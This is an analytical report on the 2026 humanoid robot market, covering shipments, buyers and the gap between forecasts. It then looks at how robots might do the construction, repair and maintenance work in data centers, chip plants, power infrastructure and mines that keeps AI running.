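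The analysts all found that humanoid robot shipments grew several-fold in a year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months.

### Who bought them

In 2025, more than 85 percent of humanoids went to shows, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Koetsier reports that a similar group of uses accounted for about 69 percent in the first half of 2026, so the share going to other work is growing.

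Counterpoint Research (2026) breaks down that half-year's total by use. Entertainment, research and data production together accounted for more than 60 percent. Service jobs, such as guiding visitors or working in unstaffed pharmacies, accounted for about 19 percent, manufacturing for 13 percent and logistics for 5 percent. Many of the entertainment robots are rented, since customers who need a robot for one event have little reason to buy it. Chinese companies, for example, rent AgiBot's small X2 for performances.

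Manufacturing and logistics account for 18 percent of the 22,000 robots, or about 4,000. If every one of them worked 5,000 hours a year at half human speed, they would do 10 million hours of human work, as much as 5,000 full-time workers. The real figure must be much lower, because a robot shipped to a factory can be a pilot or training unit. In 2025 Apptronik, Figure and Agility were still mainly running pilots and had each shipped only tens of robots, according to IDC data in IT Brief Australia.

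The research firm Smart Analytics Global disagrees. It classified more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 as "industrial and commercial", according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). "Commercial" could include robots used in shops, as guides and possibly in paid performances, which would explain much of the gap, so the figure can't be read as the share doing factory work.

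### China's lead and the bubble warning

Chinese companies made 95 percent of the humanoids that IDC counted in the first half of 2026. Customers in China bought 77.9 percent of the total, or more than 19,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). AgiBot and Unitree led every count. In 2025 they each shipped more than 5,000 robots, while Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026).

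Some of these sales are profitable, which suggests that not every company in the industry depends on investors' money. Unitree earned 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

But few of its customers depend on the robots to do a job. Puresource News reports that Chinese robot makers received orders worth more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in 2025, mostly from state-owned enterprises. Beijing has made robotics a national priority, so these buyers can have political reasons to buy a robot, which makes their orders weaker evidence of usefulness than a private factory's repeat order.

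The Chinese government warned in 2025 of a possible bubble in humanoids because commercial use was taking longer than expected. Puresource News also cites analysts who think demand is below the industry's manufacturing capacity. More than 150 companies compete in China, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). AgiBot and Unitree accounted for more than 10,000 of the roughly 13,000 robots in Omdia's 2025 count. That leaves an average of about 20 robots for each of the other Chinese companies, even if no foreign company sold any.

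A bubble could burst without the technology failing. Universities and theme parks need a limited number of robots, and a company that has built a factory to make 10,000 a year can run out of these customers before its robots are good enough for industrial work. Most of the 150 companies would then probably close or merge, but their engineers and suppliers could go to work for the remaining ones.

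### The forecasts

Analysts' forecasts cover years from 2030 to 2060. In a well-known early forecast, Goldman Sachs in 2024 raised its estimate of the 2035 market from $6 billion to $38 billion. *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) gives Omdia's forecast for 2035, and Ngo reports one from RBC Capital Markets for 2050.

| Forecaster | Published | Year | Forecast | Assumption or scope |
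|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 2030 | 446,000 a year, $15 billion | China; excludes prototypes and makers' own use |
| Smart Analytics Global | August 2026 | 2030 | 500,000 a year | No mass market for household robots within five years |
| IDC | September 2026 | 2030 | Over 750,000 a year | Use shifts from demonstrations to work |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 2030 | 1.2 million a year | Parts cost halves |
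| Goldman Sachs | Early 2024 | 2035 | 1.4 million a year, $38 billion | Works out at about $27,000 a robot |
| Omdia | January 2026 | 2035 | 2.6 million a year | AI makes robots general-purpose |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 2035 | 10 million a year | Factories and services adopt first |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | 2035 | $300 billion; $750 billion if optimistic | Advanced robots cost $20,000 to $30,000 |
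| Morgan Stanley | May 2026 | 2050 | 1 billion in use, $7.5 trillion | Up to one robot per household |
| RBC | January 2026 | 2050 | $9 trillion | China accounts for over 60% |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 2060 | 3 billion in use | 62% in homes |

Analysts have mostly raised their forecasts for humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 shipments in China that year, doubled its forecast to 28,000 in January and raised it to 50,000 in June. It also raised its 2030 forecast for China from 262,000 to 446,000. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* gave an earlier estimate of $5 trillion for the 2050 market. IDC raised its 2030 forecast from 510,000 to over 750,000 in about five months. Bank of America raised its 2030 forecast to 1.2 million from the 1 million reported in OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060*.

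Morgan Stanley's original forecast of 14,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2026 was far too low. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 worldwide looks too high, because companies would have to ship about 52,000 robots in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 is much closer to the current pace.

Forecasts of where the robots will be used look less reliable. Bank of America reproduces a Counterpoint estimate that 72 percent of installations in 2027 will be in logistics, manufacturing and the car industry. The closest comparable figure in Counterpoint's data for early 2026 was 18 percent, and most of the growth since then has come from parks, shops and public venues. To reach 72 percent, factories would have to start buying robots on a scale that no published trial yet supports.

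### The forecasters' own interests

Banks earn money when clients trade shares and when companies raise capital, so they benefit from investor interest in a new industry. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in June, it also raised its price target for Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of robot gears, from 269 to 464 yuan. *Let's get physical*, from Bank of America's brokerage arm Merrill Edge, presents the bank's forecasts to individual investors. Roland Berger and McKinsey publish studies urging manufacturers to act early and sell advice to those manufacturers, and the research firms sell market reports.

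These interests are a reason to doubt the most distant figures, which nobody can check for decades. They don't explain the near-term errors, since Morgan Stanley's first estimate for 2026 was too low. The banks also publish reasons for caution, such as Bank of America's view that today's humanoids are too fragile for round-the-clock industrial use and so expensive to repair that buyers would struggle to recover their costs.

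### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters differ much more on the number of humanoid robots than on their price. Goldman Sachs's revenue forecast implies a price of about $27,000 a robot, Morgan Stanley's 2030 figures for China imply about $34,000, and Roland Berger assumes $20,000 to $30,000. Bank of America's unit forecast for 2035 is about seven times Goldman's and nearly four times Omdia's.

Most of that gap is a difference in timing, as Bank of America's year-by-year forecast shows. The bank expects the world to ship 2.7 million robots in 2032, almost the number Omdia expects in 2035. Its forecast passes 1.4 million between 2030 and 2031, four to five years before Goldman's reaches that number. Its figure for 2028 is 500,000, the same as Smart Analytics Global's for 2030. A delay of a few years makes a large difference because the market is growing so fast. Starting from 50,000 robots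 in 2026, annual growth of 78 percent leads to 500,000 in 2030, and growth of 121 percent leads to 1.2 million.

The timing of sales depends on how soon a robot can do useful work with little supervision. In the hourly example, a robot that needs half of one person's attention costs more than a worker, and one that needs a tenth costs less than half as much. Factory demand could therefore stay low for years and then rise steeply once robots need little enough supervision to cost less than workers, so a small difference in the assumed date leads to a large difference in forecast sales.

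Analysts made most of these forecasts before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed in September 2026 that general-purpose models could control robots. If those models reduce the supervision robots need sooner than expected, the higher forecasts become more plausible. Companies already plan for more robots than analysts forecast. Tesla's line in Fremont has a design capacity of a million robots a year, nearly as many as Bank of America expects the world to buy in 2030.

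Forecasts beyond 2040 depend mostly on households. Bank of America expects 62 percent of the 3 billion robots in its forecast to be in homes, which leaves about 1.1 billion elsewhere. Homes are harder for robots to work in than factories because every room is different and nobody is on hand to clear faults. Families would also use a robot for far fewer hours than a factory would. At three hours a day, the $50,000 robot in the example would cost about $22 an hour before the cost of supervision, so household sales on this scale depend on robots becoming much cheaper and more capable.

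## Robots for data centers, chip plants and power supply

Non-humanoid robots already do some of the work that keeps AI running, in data centers, chip plants, power plants and mines, and companies are testing more. Few of the humanoid robots sold so far do this work.

### OpenAI's plan to start with infrastructure

Of the frontier AI developers, OpenAI has said most plainly that it wants robots to do this kind of work. On May 31, 2026, Sam Altman announced that the company was hiring roboticists. *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's short-term aim was robots that support the skilled workers who build infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* suggests that OpenAI may care more about the training data than about the robots.

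Supporting skilled workers is different from replacing them. Wiring a one-gigawatt data center takes about 900 electricians a year. If a robot fetched and held cable, and each electrician got 25 percent more done as a result, the same job would need

$$\frac{900}{1.25} = 720 \text{ electricians}.$$

The site could not open without those 720 electricians. While electricians are scarce, the other 180 would probably go to the next data center, so the robots would speed up construction without reducing the number of people in the trade.

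OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026), issued in January, asks for American factories that can make parts for consumer devices, robots and data centers. The robot list includes motors, bearings, permanent magnets and harmonic drives, which are compact precision gears. Gears and magnets are among the parts most likely to limit humanoid production. The data center list includes transformers, backup generators, chillers and cold plates, the metal blocks that carry heat away from chips.

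OpenAI's criteria for choosing suppliers include "meaningful use of automation and AI" in the manufacturing process. A factory that needs fewer people would presumably score better, although a wish to lower costs would be enough to explain the criterion. The company planned to collect proposals until June 2026 and choose suppliers by March 2027. It gave no budget, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026).

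In a Sources podcast episode released on September 1, Altman said OpenAI was developing both humanoids and machines for data centers, according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. He expected industrial infrastructure and manufacturing to come before homes. OpenAI had not named the humanoid's first job or shown a prototype.

OpenAI's November reorganization came 166 days after Altman's hiring post, by Huxiu's count. It moved the hardware staff to another division but kept the plan for a humanoid in 2027. iFeng reported that David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that 15 of the company's more than 800 open positions were in robotics. A search in September had returned 27, though it may also have included jobs that only mention robotics. If OpenAI chooses suppliers for robot parts next March, that will be firmer evidence of its commitment to the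 humanoid than its statements.

### Building the sites

Robots do some of the heavy work of supplying AI campuses with power. Built Robotics, an American company, uses 72-ton machines to drive the posts that hold up solar panels for Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project (Ticong, 2026, *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*). Solar farms suit robots because building them means repeating the same operation thousands of times on open ground.

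Work inside a data center is harder to automate. Electricians pull cable through crowded trays, connect it to switchgear and test each circuit, and pipefitters do similar work on the cooling system. Meta says it needs more of these workers and has started programs meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers each year, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). That investment suggests Meta doesn't expect robots to do the work within a few years.

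Companies can also reduce on-site labor by moving work to a factory. On December 1 Nvidia announced that the manufacturer Foxconn would build data center modules in Houston, with the computers already installed and tested. The first are expected in early 2027. 第一财经's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026) reports that a customer could have one running as little as 14 days after delivery. The 14 days do not include preparing the site, which involves the foundations, the grid connection and much of the cooling. Still, an electrician who wires the same module every day works faster than one who wires a different room each week, and the repeated work would also be easier for a robot.

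### Servers and cables

Meta has the best-documented trials of robots inside data centers, because current and former employees described them to WIRED. The company already regularly uses self-driving tuggers to move heavy server racks, and wheeled robots to track inventory at sites including Iowa and Virginia, tbreak reports. The inventory robot struggles with corners and cables on the floor. Meta is testing whether it can also look for failed equipment, but its camera can't tell a red warning light from a green one.

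The newer trials involve repairs. At Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two robots from Watney Robotics have practiced swapping network cables since June 2025. The two-armed robots work more slowly than a technician, and a person supervises each one. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that restarts servers by cutting the power. In Ohio, ABB machines reseat components, pulling them out and pushing them back in to fix bad connections.

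One Meta worker who knows the job estimated that a successful cable robot could eliminate up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. No such robot exists yet, and Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the startup Exclaim Robotics, sees "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution" across the industry.

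Cables are difficult for several reasons at once. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), which tests robots on this kind of work, describes racks where less than a millimeter separates some cables and others bend at sharp angles. The robot has to replace one connector without disturbing its neighbors, and people still commonly install, route and replace the cables. Operators also expect more than 99.99 percent uptime, which allows

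$$0.0001 \times 365 \times 24 \times 60 \approx 53 \text{ minutes}$$

of downtime a year. A robot that knocked a working cable loose could use up much of that allowance in one accident.

Microsoft has a research group working toward data centers that maintain themselves. Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes robots that plug in network connectors using admittance control, a method in which the robot measures the force on the plug and lets the force determine how it moves. In a simple version, the controller sets the plug's speed to

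$$v = \frac{F_{\text{target}} - F_{\text{measured}}}{b},$$

where $b$ determines how strongly the robot responds. Suppose the target is 10 newtons and $b$ is 2,000 newton-seconds per meter. While the plug is in open air, the sensor measures nothing, and the plug moves forward at 5 millimeters a second. If it hits the rim of the port and the force jumps to 30 newtons, the speed becomes minus 10 millimeters a second, so the robot backs away before it breaks anything. It can then shift the plug slightly and try again. When the force stays low as the plug advances, the robot has probably found the opening.

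With this method, Microsoft's robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch from a GB200 system, the generation before GB300. Microsoft describes the success rate as high but doesn't give a number. The group also built a chopstick-like tool that slides between cables and parts them so that a second arm can reach the port. The tool has worked in simulation and on real robot arms with randomly arranged cables. Amazon's stowing robot similarly uses a plank to make room on a shelf.

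These results are compatible with Meta's doubts. Microsoft showed that a robot can handle the connectors on one switch in a laboratory, but a technician at Altoona works with whole rows of running machines cabled by other people.

### One leaking cooling line

When a server fails, software often diagnoses the fault and a person repairs it. *HardwareDx* (2026), a paper on a system for data center repairs, describes the steps that usually follow: a monitoring program notices errors and takes the machine offline, tests look for the cause, software chooses a repair, considering what technicians have already tried, and a technician carries it out. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, most of which can need more than one kind of repair.

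This resembles the arrangement Cotra and Lee discuss, in which an AI system directs a person's manual work. Some Meta technicians told WIRED that they expect the company to hire lower-paid people who mainly follow an AI system's instructions. A robot would do the manual work as well.

Repairing a coolant leak takes a lot of work by hand. Many AI servers run liquid coolant through cold plates on their chips, and it can leak through a loose fitting or worn seal. The table lists the steps of a typical repair and the closest robot work for each.

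| Step in the repair | Who or what does it now | Closest robot work |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the leak and shut the server down | Sensors and software | Already automatic |
| Find the wet fitting among the hoses | Technician | Meta is testing its inventory robot for inspections |
| Isolate the power and close the valves | Technician | Meta's Kinova arm cuts power to servers |
| Unplug the cables and pull out the server | Technician | Microsoft's robot unplugs connectors in a laboratory |
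| Dry the coolant and check the machines below | Technician | Not among the jobs in Meta's or Microsoft's trials |
| Replace the seal and tighten the fitting | Technician | Foxconn's wheeled humanoids tighten screws in factories |
| Test the repaired line under pressure | Technician with a gauge | Researchers have proposed machines for this |
| Slide the server back and reconnect each cable | Technician | Microsoft's laboratory robot; Meta's aren't ready for GB300 cabling |
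| Refill the coolant and remove trapped air | Technician | Not among the jobs in Meta's or Microsoft's trials |
| Test the server and return it to service | Software, with a technician on call | Mostly automatic |

The eight middle steps all need a person. Researchers are improving the first step. For example, *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) covers predicting leaks as well as detecting them. Better forecasts give the technician more notice, but the technician still has to replace the seal.

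A robot would have to get through all eight steps in a row. If it succeeded at each one 98 percent of the time, the rate Xiaomi reports for its nut station, its chance of finishing a repair without help would be

$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85.$$

About one repair in seven would still need a technician, and a robot that got the sixth step wrong could leave a second leak. At 99.9 percent per step, the robot would need help with fewer than one repair in a hundred. No published results for the robots in these trials come close to that reliability.

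### Server assembly at Foxconn

Building a server is easier to automate than repairing one, because the same parts reach the same station all day. Foxconn (Hon Hai) builds AI servers for Nvidia. In 2025 Tom's Hardware covered a report that the two companies were discussing using humanoid robots at Foxconn's new plant in Houston. They hoped to start in the first quarter of 2026, when the plant was due to begin making GB300 servers. Foxconn had reportedly trained the robots to pick up objects, insert cables and do assembly work. The report didn't specify the number or design of the robots.

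A June 2026 post by Nvidia describes wheeled humanoids working in Foxconn's factories, where they pick up and place parts, use both arms together and tighten screws with controlled force. They do this assembly work on hardware like the machines that run AI, so they are more relevant to AI's supply chain than humanoids in car plants. The post doesn't list inserting cables, the hardest job in the 2025 plan, among their tasks.

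In October Nvidia and Foxconn announced that robots had improved the success rates of critical steps in assembling the GB300 NVL72, a complete rack of AI chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). ServerNews, a Russian trade site, describes the robots as specialized machines. As at XPeng's factory, most of the automation appears to be equipment built for one job, although Nvidia titled its own account "machines that make machines", a phrase similar to humanoid makers' slogans.

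Foxconn's clearest published gain came from software that checks assembly. The startup DeepHow is developing an AI agent that tracks the motions of assembling GB300 circuit boards and compares them with the standard procedure. Nvidia reports that it helps raise first-pass yield, the share of boards that need no rework, by 3 percent. If that means three percentage points and the yield started at 90 percent, the share needing rework would fall from 10 percent to 7. That would be a useful reduction, but software that teaches and checks a standard procedure mainly helps where people do the assembly.

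### Chip plants and Terafab

Chipmakers automated the movement of wafers long ago. In a modern plant, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed pods of up to 25 wafers between machines, and small robots load the wafers. This fits Lee's guess that most people in a fab are there to keep the machines working. NVIDIA (2025) lists the chipmaker TSMC among the customers building digital twins of their factories, detailed virtual copies that engineers use to test a layout or process before changing the real one. A digital twin may help engineers plan repairs, but people still have to carry them out.

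The hardest repairs involve lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the ones that print the finest patterns. Inside each of these, a laser hits tiny drops of tin tens of thousands of times a second, and a curved mirror collects the light they give off. Tin gradually coats the mirror. To replace it, engineers stop the machine, open the vacuum chamber and lift out the mirror with special equipment. They fit and align a clean one, restore the vacuum, check for leaks and print test wafers before production restarts.

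A general technician can't safely service ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML trains engineers for particular models and stations them near its customers' plants. Only a few hundred of these machines exist, so there are few chances to practice, and a single mistake can stop a large part of a plant. Every advanced chip in an AI data center depends on these engineers, who would be among the hardest people to replace with robots.

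Tesla plans to make its own chips at Terafab, a plant in Austin. On the October earnings call, Musk said Tesla would begin installing equipment in the first half of 2027, produce its first test chip around May or June, and make useful chips in volume by the third quarter of 2028, according to a transcript published by Eastmoney. The investment could exceed $100 billion. Musk expects the plant to relieve shortages of logic chips, memory and packaging, and considers it close to essential for Optimus.

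Terafab would give Tesla control of another part of its supply chain, but that part would still need people. Tesla will need engineers from its equipment suppliers to install the machines, and because it has never run an advanced chip plant, it will probably need more outside help at first than TSMC does. Tesla's record of missing its Optimus dates suggests that volume production is unlikely before late 2028.

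### Power plants, lines and mines

Robots in power plants mostly do inspections, as Boston Dynamics' Spot does. A robot that finds a hot bearing spares a worker the walk and may prevent an unplanned shutdown. A human crew still has to replace the bearing, which involves shutting down the equipment, lifting out heavy parts and aligning the new ones, often in a space designed for a person.

Meta developed Bombyx, a robot that travels along medium-height power lines and wraps fiber-optic cable around them. In *bombyx*, an engineering post, Meta (2023) announced that it would license the technology to the Japanese company Hibot and described it as a way to help human workers connect remote places. Bombyx extends the network that users need to reach AI systems, but it doesn't repair the lines it travels on. After a storm, line crews still have to clear the trees, set new poles and rejoin the wires.

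Mining has used large robots for longer. Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008. The company estimated that in 2017 each one worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less. The trucks follow mapped roads that the mine controls, much as Amazon's robots follow marked floors. Mechanics still change the trucks' tires and rebuild their engines. Small mines have less reason to automate because they spread the cost over fewer tons. Several specialized materials in chips come from much smaller operations than an iron ore mine.

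### Shortages and rare repairs

Most companies that want infrastructure robots are short of workers, and training enough skilled tradespeople will take years of apprenticeships. A robot that worked half as fast as an electrician could still be worth buying if no electrician were available.

Saving on wages is a weaker reason to use robots. If a large campus employed 200 technicians at $100,000 a year each, replacing them all would save $20 million a year. That is little compared with the tens of billions of dollars a campus can cost, and far less than the $4.2 billion a year that Amazon could save in its warehouses. Operators therefore care more about keeping machines running than about how many people that takes.

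A data center can also tolerate a slow robot better than a car plant can. Binder's estimate of $425,000 for a server comes to

$$\frac{425{,}000}{5 \times 8{,}760} \approx 9.70 \text{ dollars an hour}$$

over five years. If a robot took two hours longer than a technician to replace a part in one server, the delay would cost about $20. GPT-6 Astra's long pauses make it useless on a line with a 37-second cycle, but they would matter much less here. The exception is a shared part, such as a main switch or a cooling pump, whose failure can idle hundreds of servers.

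The main obstacle is the variety of repairs. A site with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a machine, would have 12,500 machines. If each machine needed one repair a year, the site would have about 34 repairs a day. If those were spread evenly over 100 kinds of part, each kind would fail about once every three days. By comparison, Xiaomi's robots could attempt their nut-installation task about 380 times in a single shift.

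Hardware failures in data centers aren't spread evenly across parts. If a few kinds of part cause most of them, a robot could learn to fix those and leave the rest to people, as Amazon's stowing robot does with the awkward fifth of items. Data centers could then need far fewer technicians per server, though every site would still need some. The uneven spread of failures probably explains why Meta and Microsoft both started with network cables and connectors.

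Chip plants and power stations offer robots few chances to practice. A transformer may run for decades before it fails, and the crew that replaces it faces high voltages, a heavy load and a site that differs from the last one. A failed attempt could destroy equipment that takes years to replace, or kill someone.

### Would a robot trained elsewhere do this work?

People who study these companies could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about whether commercial robotics threatens the jobs that AI depends on.

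One view is that the robotics industry is building robots for other uses. Amazon's million robots carry shelves and parcels, carmakers want robots to sort parts, and Tesla, Figure and 1X want to sell robots for homes. AI developers' investments often follow the same pattern. Huxiu reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek paid about 141 million yuan (roughly $20 million) for shares in Unitree when Unitree went public. Unitree's customers include many universities, hobbyists and performers. On this view, improving shelf-carrying robots does not help develop robots that can replace a lithography mirror, and the markets for critical repairs are too small to attract much investment.

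According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake argues that companies working on factory floors collect physical data that general datasets can't reproduce. This data is specific to each site, such as how stiff a particular latch is or which hose always sticks. O'Shei adds that relying on a large model in a remote data center brings delays and connection failures that industrial customers won't accept.

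Cotra's comparison with language models supports the other view, that it matters little which customer a robot was built for if its abilities are general. In October Nvidia reported that an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8 percent of attempts on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, compared with 51 percent for a specialized robot model. The agent used OpenAI's coding software, Codex, but Astra reached 66.3 percent when it generated the robot's actions directly, Huxiu reports. Astra had no special training for the tasks, so a company that wanted a robot for data centers might not need to collect years of data there first.

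Some recent robotics research with general aims already includes tasks close to server repair. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system where coding agents, including versions of Codex and Claude Code, train real robots by choosing a method, running it and improving it. The tasks include seating GPUs in the thin sockets of a motherboard, pushing pins into four-millimeter holes and cutting the tail off a zip tie. Once people have set up the test environment, the agents can work on their own, and success rates rise faster with more robots and more computing. A company with thousands of spare servers could set up many such stations.

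Tedrake's argument is strongest for equipment that is rare and varies from place to place, such as old substations and lithography machines that few people know how to repair. It is weaker for servers, because Foxconn assembles GB300 racks in large numbers to one design, and a robot that learned to plug in their cables at the factory would handle nearly the same cables at Altoona. O'Shei's objection is also somewhat weaker in a data center, where the robot may work a few meters from the chips that run its model, although most of Astra's delay comes from the model's reasoning, not the network.

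The best evidence so far on how well skills transfer comes from car plants. Xiaomi's robots had reached 98 percent on the nut job but only about 90 percent on two newer ones. This suggests that a robot moved to new work may soon be able to give a good demonstration, but has to become reliable at each job separately. In car plants, that can take months. For a repair that comes up twice a year, the robot would need a very good simulator or a model that makes far fewer mistakes on its first attempt.

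Operators could also change the equipment to suit simpler robots, as Amazon did with its warehouses. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) studies data centers in space, where sending a technician is impractical, and proposes several specialized machines instead of one humanoid. Servers would come in cartridges. A machine like a tool changer would pull out a failed cartridge, fetch a replacement, press it into place while measuring the force, test the electrical and cooling connections, and return the slot to service. Arms with interchangeable tools would handle pumps and power equipment.

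The same design could work on the ground, and it avoids most of the steps in the coolant repair above. But data centers would have to replace their current racks and cabling at a time when their owners are in a hurry to build. Failed cartridges would also go to a workshop for repair, where a technician would change the seal unless the workshop had robots too.
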